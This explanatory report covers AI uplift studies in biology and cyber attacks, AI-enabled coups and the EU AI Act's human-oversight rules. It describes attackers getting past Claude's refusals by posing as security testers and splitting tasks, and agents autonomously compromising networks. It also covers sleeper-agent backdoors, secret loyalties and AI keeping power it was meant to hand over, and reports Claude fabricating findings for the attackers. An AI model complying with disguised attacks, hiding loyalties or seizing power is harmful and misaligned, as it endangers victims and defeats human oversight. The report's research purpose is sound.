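Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, at 8% and 16%. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

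### Help part of the way

AI seems to have helped people get further, though it did not help more of them finish. The clearest sign is in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the corresponding probability was 2.5%. This second comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, and they did not drop out at random. The group with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

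Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had committed to in advance.

They also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the group with AI was ahead on 21 of them, all but the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than winning 21 of 22 coin tosses, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead.

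Modest gains on each task could still matter because they can multiply over a long procedure. If AI made each of three unrelated tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely (1.4³). That is slightly above the top of the trial's interval for the whole sequence, so compounding on that scale looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025. Weaker compounding could easily have gone undetected, because there were only nine successes.

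### The same question on a computer

Another February 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), reported a very large effect. The researchers, from the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each worked either only with AI or only without it.

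Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts who used the internet but no AI were available for four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI outscored the experts on three. Almost 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little difficulty.

Even with a fourfold gain in accuracy, novices using AI got most answers wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the paper, puts their overall accuracy at about 17%, compared with about 5% for novices without AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about why laboratory experiments fail, experts averaged 22% and novices with AI 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help.

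Part of that last gap may come from comparing newer models with the ones the novices used. But Zhang and colleagues also found that AI alone often beat novices with AI, and concluded that people were not using the models as well as they could. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same shortfall in other kinds of work when they pooled the experiments described earlier.

### How both results can hold

A risk ratio depends on how well people do without AI. In cell culture, 55% succeeded with the internet alone, so AI could not have quadrupled the success rate. The computer problems were hard to answer with a search engine, which left AI a lot of room to help. But many laboratory techniques are on video, and both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM.

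Someone who answers a test question can copy the model's reply and be finished, but in the laboratory even a correct reply is useful only if the novice carries it out properly. A wrong reply can use up days before anything visibly fails, though an expert might have spotted it at once. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

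The novices were not very good at using the models. Two in five never uploaded a picture to a model, although a picture might have revealed what had gone wrong. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

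Poor teamwork between people and AI did a lot of damage in the hospital experiments, but here it limits the harm, because information that a user fails to get from the model can't contribute to a weapon. Nobody designed this protection, and companies are working to remove it because they want users to get better answers from vaguer questions.

On the computer tasks, the AI often did better without the novice. But an LLM that controls no equipment can't do laboratory work by itself. If a novice made a virus with an LLM's help and could not have made it otherwise, that would therefore be a clear case of joint harm, even if the LLM had supplied nearly all of the knowledge.

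### How much of the failure was the models' fault

The trial's result left open whether novices failed because they lacked manual skill or because they got bad advice. To find out, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looks closely at cloning. Cloning begins with choosing materials and a method, which a person can do entirely on paper, so the models should have been most likely to help there.

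Of the 77 people with AI, 60 asked for materials. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of materials in their last attempt, and four more chose the right materials but the wrong method. The original count had made the failures look like a lack of practical skill, because it recorded 56 people as asking for the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) as completing the task. But many of the 56 had asked for other items too.

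Only 29 people could therefore have succeeded in the lab, and 12 (41%) did. Of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 were already taking the wrong approach before their practical skill mattered.

If all 60 had started with the right choices and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed cloning instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high because, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, people who accepted bad advice may also have been clumsier or less careful at the bench. The group without AI did about as well overall, at 18%, so bad advice from a model was not the only cause of failure.

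Still, the finding changes what the trial implies about risk, because practical skill improves slowly, whereas a new model can replace bad advice with good advice as soon as it is released. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The analysis included no laboratory work with the newer models, so the size of the improvement at the bench is unknown.

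### Other trials, old and new

The earliest controlled trials found little difference between people with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people had either GPT-4 or only the internet. The two groups' results differed slightly, but not significantly. In a RAND exercise, teams planned attacks with or without the models of summer 2023, and there was no significant difference in how workable their plans were. People still cite both studies, but the models are so old that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

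Later trials of written work mostly found that AI helped. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had non-experts write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology task. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds would raise a 10% success rate to about 34%, and a 50% success rate to about 82%.

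AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had an LLM, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This is the opposite of what Hong and colleagues found for cell culture. AISI gives no success rate for people without AI on those tasks, so the studies don't yet measure uplift. The heavier users may also simply have been more persistent.

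In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial that comes closer to testing the combined system, because it also tested the AI alone. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virus that other scientists had already described in print. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview working alone as an agent averaged 4.0 over five attempts, so adding a biologist did not measurably improve the protocols.

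The protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those written with the internet alone, but none was complete, and even the best contained two critical failures. A protocol with four fatal mistakes is much better than one with six, but both would fail in the laboratory. Practical uplift could therefore appear quite suddenly, when a model removes the last few mistakes after several generations that improved only the scores.

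In a companion trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophe, and graders thought no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The same fault kept Brooks going for three weeks, but here it protected other people by leaving flaws in the plans uncorrected. A developer that makes its model stop flattering users like Brooks, for their sake, will also make it better at finding the flaws in a plan for a weapon.

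Amazon tested planning by people with only a little relevant education. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) separated help with making a plan from scratch from help with improving a plan the person had already written. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. The model produced a confirmed, material improvement only for radiological weapons, and none for biological ones. All these trials test only what people can write down in a few days, which is the part of the work where AI helps most.

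### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for the part of their skill that nobody writes down, such as telling at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly next to someone with years of experience. On this view, an LLM makes the written instructions easier to find, but the hard part is carrying them out. An analysis from the University of Cambridge similarly calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

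Others think AI is already overcoming this barrier. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that LLMs can substitute for knowledge that used to take people decades to acquire. According to an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, the barrier was overstated to begin with, and current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure.

The two sides partly mean different things by "tacit". Some knowledge is tacit only because no author thought to include it, and a model trained on thousands of accounts of failed experiments may be able to supply it on request. A model might also recognise problems in photographs, since AISI found that in mid-2025 models began to outperform experts on questions about pictures of laboratory problems. Other knowledge is manual skill, which comes only with practice. A model can reduce the amount of practice a beginner needs by explaining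 each failure, but it can't replace practice.

Active Site's trial provides some evidence for each side. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves cell culture, which was expected to be hard for beginners because people normally learn it from a mentor. It was also the core task that most people completed. Meanwhile, 31 people with AI failed at a task that only required making a choice on paper. These results count against the idea that hands-on skill is what mainly stops beginners. But more than four in five people in each group failed to produce the virus, so laboratory work as a whole was still a barrier for people with eight weeks to learn it.

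An attacker outside the trial would also face a higher barrier. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, and its participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step on a long pathway with technical, practical and motivational obstacles. She cautions against finding this reassuring, because nobody knows how to test the whole pathway and the available evidence consists of snapshots of its parts. An attacker might also have advantages that the participants lacked, such as more than eight weeks to work.

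### Old trials and new models

According to METR, four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and by late 2026 it was several generations old. The finding of no significant uplift therefore applies to models that few people would now choose.

A trial that finds no uplift goes out of date faster than one that finds some. If a beginner could do something dangerous with a model from 2025, a beginner could almost certainly do it with a better model from 2026, provided that somebody had removed the safeguards. But a beginner who failed with the 2025 model might succeed with the later one. The results from the group without AI will stay useful for longer, because the internet changes more slowly than the models do. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many beginners could do this work without AI.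 In the trial, about 7% did it within eight weeks, and researchers can compare results from later models with that figure.

The forecasters expected slow progress. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They did not yet know that bad advice accounted for so many failures in cloning, and they had already misjudged the trial once. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate only roughly doubled, even though people with AI succeeded five times as often in this scenario, presumably because the forecasters expected many other obstacles to remain.

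AI companies have acted without waiting for a repeat of Active Site's trial. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known biological weapons to people with a basic technical background, and it released a separate version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards in biology. This precaution doesn't show what beginners can achieve in a laboratory, but it is the more sensible default when the last large trial tested models more than a year old. Chan and colleagues say that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Active Site's trial did not include practised biologists, so even a repeat with current models could miss the users who matter most.

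Such safeguards protect only against people who use that company's service. RAND researchers tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found them about as capable as the frontier models. Removing the open-weight models' safeguards was cheap and, in Guerra's words, "pretty trivial".

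## One person using AI in place of many accomplices

Large crimes have usually needed many helpers, who cost money, make mistakes, and can refuse or go to the police. In an attack on a computer network, an AI agent can both explain the work and do it, because the attack happens entirely on computers. A beginner in a laboratory, by contrast, has to carry out an LLM's advice by hand.

Suppose each helper in a plot has a 5% chance of giving it away. A plot with one helper stays secret 95% of the time, one with 20 helpers 36% (0.95²⁰), and one with 50 helpers 8%. Real plotters pick people they trust, so the chance of staying secret probably falls more slowly, but each helper they can do without still lowers their risk of exposure.

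Like human accomplices, AI models can refuse to help, and the major developers train theirs to do so. But the person asking can often reword a refused request and try again. If a model refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A person who refuses to join a robbery knows about the plan and could report it. With an AI model, the main risk for the person asking is that the AI company notices and closes the account.

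### Two operations in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and demand money in exchange for not publishing it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies.

The criminal set the aim, supplied a file of preferred methods and claimed to be an authorised security tester. Claude looked for vulnerable organisations, helped break into their networks and decided which data to take. It used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and it wrote the ransom notes. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

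Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later Anthropic wrote that people had still been directing the work. These descriptions could both be accurate if Claude took part in every stage under the criminal's direction. Klein also said that one sophisticated person could now do what might have taken a team of them. On that description, a criminal using AI could work without colleagues but might still need to be skilled.

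The second operation was an espionage campaign that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

People chose the targets and built the software that gave Claude its tasks. They also decided when to move from looking at a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to keep. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that each intrusion campaign required people to make perhaps four to six important decisions.

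In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 such efforts at once. In practice, the attackers spent some of that time checking everything Claude reported, because it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

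The group got around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by pretending to be a security company and splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless. A human accomplice who did all those tasks might have worked out their combined purpose. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the campaign because it went on for so long.

Security researchers disputed how much of this was new. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other companies would need to check whether the same group had attacked them.

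Parts of Anthropic's own account support the critics. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. Anthropic's announcement, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), first reported a peak of thousands of requests per second. Anthropic later corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, which an ordinary script can manage. But a script can't read a stolen database and judge which parts a spy would want, so the share of the work Claude did is better evidence of what it added than its speed. Anthropic puts that share at 80% to 90%, though this is the company's own estimate of how attackers used its product.

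### The cases of 2026

In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, free software that coordinates AI agents for penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own network attacked to find weaknesses. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, an operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal, and the agents divide up the work and do most of it. The operator can watch on a dashboard and step in.

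Criminals and spies were using ARTEX by August. In November the FBI warned that it let small groups run several campaigns at once and let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The table gives three of the cases in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

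| Attackers | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-speaking attacker, who also used Claude Code | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| Seven suspects whom South Korean police arrested | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |
| A group that Microsoft links to China | More than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise, an IT software company | At least 162 customers compromised |

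The seven suspects attacked about 13 organisations each, which is a lot for a small gang, but nobody has reported how many they could have attacked without AI. The bank attacker may not have worked alone, since International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* refers to "attackers". According to the same article, the South Korean institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, so a less capable tool might also have succeeded against them.

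ARTEX has no AI model of its own but can connect to many. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that complied without objecting when an attacker described the work as testing. Attackers can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, where no company can see the requests or close the account. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

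Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. After one attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, some services were still offline a week later. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the attack "AI-enabled", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, but nobody has said publicly how many people were behind it. "AI-assisted" can describe a gang that used a chatbot to write one email, so the number of reports doesn't show how many accomplices AI replaced. The NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, according to its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

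### A network compromised without human help

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

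AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models gained administrative control of a fictional company's research systems without human help. AISI had not planted a way in, and it gave the models only the objective. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
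|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model never fails, because a model that failed 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing that (0.78¹² = 0.05). But an attacker who can afford 60 runs can tolerate that failure rate.

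AISI acknowledges that the test conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from doing such work. The network had automatic protection, but no security team was watching it or responding. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start, though they still had no login details. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, did not use cloud services.

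The missing security team is probably the most important of these, because an attacker has unlimited time on a network that nobody watches. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks by themselves, because many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

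The result shows that a model can now do all of the work inside such a network, whatever share Claude actually did in the 2025 espionage case. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models had no internet access during the test, so they could not look up a solution. AISI did not measure how much a model could help a human attacker, but said that a person steering it might improve the results.

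### When the person only gives the order

An attack like this would still be joint harm under the strict definition, because most people who could give the model its objective couldn't break in themselves. But this would be true however little the person did, so the definition doesn't distinguish a partner in the attack from someone who only starts it.

A more useful test of whether a person and an AI are working together is to imagine that the person disappears after the first instruction. In the espionage campaign, Claude would have been left waiting for approval. If the attackers had removed the approval steps, Claude would have carried on with passwords that didn't work, with nobody to correct it. The attackers and Claude were therefore working together. In the AISI test, the researchers did nothing after setting the objective, so an attack of that kind is better described as harm by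 AI under human direction.

Someone who has to approve six decisions during an attack has six chances to make a mistake, lose their nerve or get caught, but someone who gives one order has no such chances after giving it. In the biology trial, novices who used the models badly got less dangerous help from them, but a user has few chances to make mistakes with an agent that needs only a target.

Responsibility is usually easier to assign here than in the car crashes or the Minab strike. A person who orders a break-in is to blame for it, just as someone who hires a burglar is. Blame is harder to assign when the agent goes beyond its instructions. Suppose an operator tells an agent to break into one bank's computers, and the agent gets in through a supplier that also runs a hospital's computers, which then fail. The operator deserves blame for taking an obvious risk, but did not choose the hospital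 and may not know it was affected.

### Seizing power with an AI workforce

A coup needs more helpers than almost any other crime. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of a new German government. Many civil servants refused to work for him, a general strike shut down transport and power, and the plotters gave up within days.

Even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going, and all of these people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection by doing their jobs, so that a small group could take power without their consent and then keep it. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. According to Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled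 coups*, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects, even in established democracies.

| Route | How a small group could use it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader | Laws and models that refuse unlawful orders |
| Secret loyalty | Someone builds a hidden allegiance into AI systems that other people then put to use | Inspections that find it |
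| Exclusive access | A few people control AI far better than anyone else's, and use it to plan, hack or design weapons | Rivals with AI that is nearly as good |

The first premise, that plotters depend on other people, is true, but this dependence does not reliably stop them. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. AI would therefore remove a check that already fails often, though in a stable democracy that check may keep anyone from trying.

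Replacing a coup plotter's helpers with AI is hard because software can handle a ministry's paperwork but can't guard a bridge. Armies and police forces in 2026 still consist mostly of people, and the machines to replace them would have to come from factories where people work. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could carry out such a coup soon, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger permanently. Armies have military reasons to buy autonomous weapons, and a plotter could take over machines that a government had already bought. Davidson and colleagues also note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

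AI soldiers that refused unlawful orders would restore the check that human soldiers can provide, and Davidson and colleagues want governments and developers to require such refusals. AI soldiers might even refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts. However, copies of one model are likely to make the same decision. Suppose a coup needs 20 units and each human commander has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If copies of a single model with the same 10% chance command all 20 units and decide alike, the chance of any refusal is only 10%. An army could make the decisions more independent by using models from several developers.

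A refusal also depends on the model recognising what it is being asked to do. The spies of 2025 got past Claude's training by telling it a false story and giving it small tasks. A head of state would have real authority, and could describe each step of a coup as a lawful response to an emergency. Judges and generals often disagree about which side is acting lawfully in such a crisis, so it is unclear what a law-abiding model should do.

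Experiments provide some evidence on whether secret loyalties can be removed or detected. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Samuel Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data. Inspections can therefore work, but a company whose leader had planted a secret loyalty would have good reason to limit the inspectors' access.

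Making an AI system secretly loyal to someone would normally require engineers, any of whom could object. Davidson and colleagues worry that once AI systems do most of the research that produces their successors, a chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could then pass the loyalty on, and no employee would need to be involved at any stage. This would require the AI systems to hide the loyalty from everyone else's AI as well, which none of these experiments tested.

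The best objection to the third route is that rivals may soon have similar AI. The NCSC cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to six months, so a plotter's advantage might not last long. But even a short lead can matter a great deal, because a coup can be over in days and capabilities can jump from one version to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while its successor solved it in every completed run. Davidson and colleagues also expect the lead to grow if the best AI speeds up the research behind the next version.

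Wider access to powerful AI models protects against a coup but also helps criminals. If only one company had the best model, its leaders would have a dangerous advantage. But if everyone could download a comparable model, another gang using ARTEX could download it too. Giving early access to several governments, courts and independent evaluators would be a compromise, though any of them could abuse the model or lose control of it.

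A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued on the forum LessWrong that plotters who replace their human helpers with AI have to trust it, because they no longer have enough people to control it. If the AI has aims of its own, it could keep the power it was supposed to hand over. This might deter cautious plotters, but if a reckless one went ahead, everyone else would be at risk from both the plotter and the AI.

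Together, these objections weaken the argument much more for an outsider with a rented model than for someone who already governs. An outsider needs stolen weapons, a secret lead in AI, or AI systems with a hidden loyalty that nobody finds. A head of state can openly buy AI for the army and the civil service, give good reasons for each purchase, and realize only later that few people are left who could refuse an order.

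### Losing influence without a plotter

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose power without anyone setting out to take it. They start from the same dependence on people that Davidson and colleagues describe, but apply it to the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over more of these roles, that reason weakens, even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

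For example, suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A policy that cuts everyone's wages by 10% would cost the government 8% of its revenue, so the finance minister has a selfish reason to oppose it. If AI does most of the work and wage taxes bring in only 20% of revenue, the same policy would cost the government 2%. The minister may still care about wage earners, but has less of a selfish reason to oppose the policy.

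Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce one another. Companies that replace staff with AI grow richer and can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour automation. If AI also produces much of what people read and watch, voters may find it harder to recognise what is happening and organise against it. People could end up unable to secure even the resources they need to live, as in Critch and Russell's story of automated firms.

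Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that this would happen if developers could make AI do what its users intend at little extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems which policies and investments would protect them, and act on the advice. Shareholders in the automated companies would also keep their shares even when the companies no longer had any employees.

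Retired people are another apparent counterexample, since many governments pay them pensions and compete for their votes even though most no longer work. Their position differs somewhat because they live among workers who expect to retire and would resist a government that stopped paying pensions. Still, laws, elections and family ties can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least for decades.

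The reply to Greenblatt is that good advice doesn't remove the competition in that story. A manager whose AI warns that replacing staff will weaken people's influence may still have to do it to stay in business. People would have to act together, through taxes, ownership rules or limits on automation, while governments still needed their support.

Neither side has strong evidence yet, because no society has run without human labour. Greenblatt's objection is most convincing for people who own a lot, since they would still have an income if they lost their jobs. It is less convincing for people who live on wages, because they would have votes and good advice but no work to withhold if a government ignored them.

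## The legal duty to keep a human in charge

Governments often respond to the risks of AI by requiring human oversight, which means that a person can check, correct or stop an AI system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is one of the most detailed rules of this kind, but it does not apply yet. Meanwhile, courts have had to work out under older laws how much a person must contribute to a decision for it to count as human.

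### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, these include AI in products that need an outside safety check before sale, such as some medical devices, and AI for listed uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The uses listed in Statewatch's *Annex I* include assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, scoring their credit and pricing their life and health insurance. A hospital's warning score would probably count as a medical device. Allan Brooks's chatbot would not normally be high-risk, and the Act excludes purely military systems.

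The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out five paragraphs:

1. Providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as in the intended use.
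3. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
4. The provider must supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".
5. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance from camera footage, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

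The table pairs the five abilities in paragraph 4 with earlier cases. Article 14 did not apply to any of these cases, but they show what each ability is for.

| Overseers must be able to | Earlier case |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong | Some military staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated records |
| Remain aware that people tend to rely on its output too much | Nursing students followed misleading predictions |
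| Interpret its output correctly | The display on the USS Vincennes did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing |
| Ignore, override or reverse its output | ETS staff could reject the software's flags but confirmed more than half |
| Stop it safely, with a button or something similar | Summer Yue could not stop her email agent from her phone |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, but it only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. The article does not require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes.

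The word "separately" matters in the two-person rule because a second check adds little if both people rely on the same information, as the reviewers at Minab did. If EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can waive the rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### Who must act, and by when

Deployers have separate duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when a system on the high-risk list helps make decisions about them.

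This division of duties is poorly matched to the causes of automation bias. Suppose a provider sells a program for screening benefit claims, with a clear warning against relying on it too much, and the deployer allows each caseworker 90 seconds per file. The caseworkers know about the bias but have no time to question the program's results. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A regulator could say that 90 seconds is not "necessary support", but Article 26 sets no minimum time per case.

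Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, and providers may keep selling new units of the same model. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.) This gives providers a reason to leave a confusing screen alone, because a major redesign to help overseers could bring the product under the rules.

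The same regulation weakened the Act's training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

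The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score but, citing trade secrets, would not reveal how it had weighted her data. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

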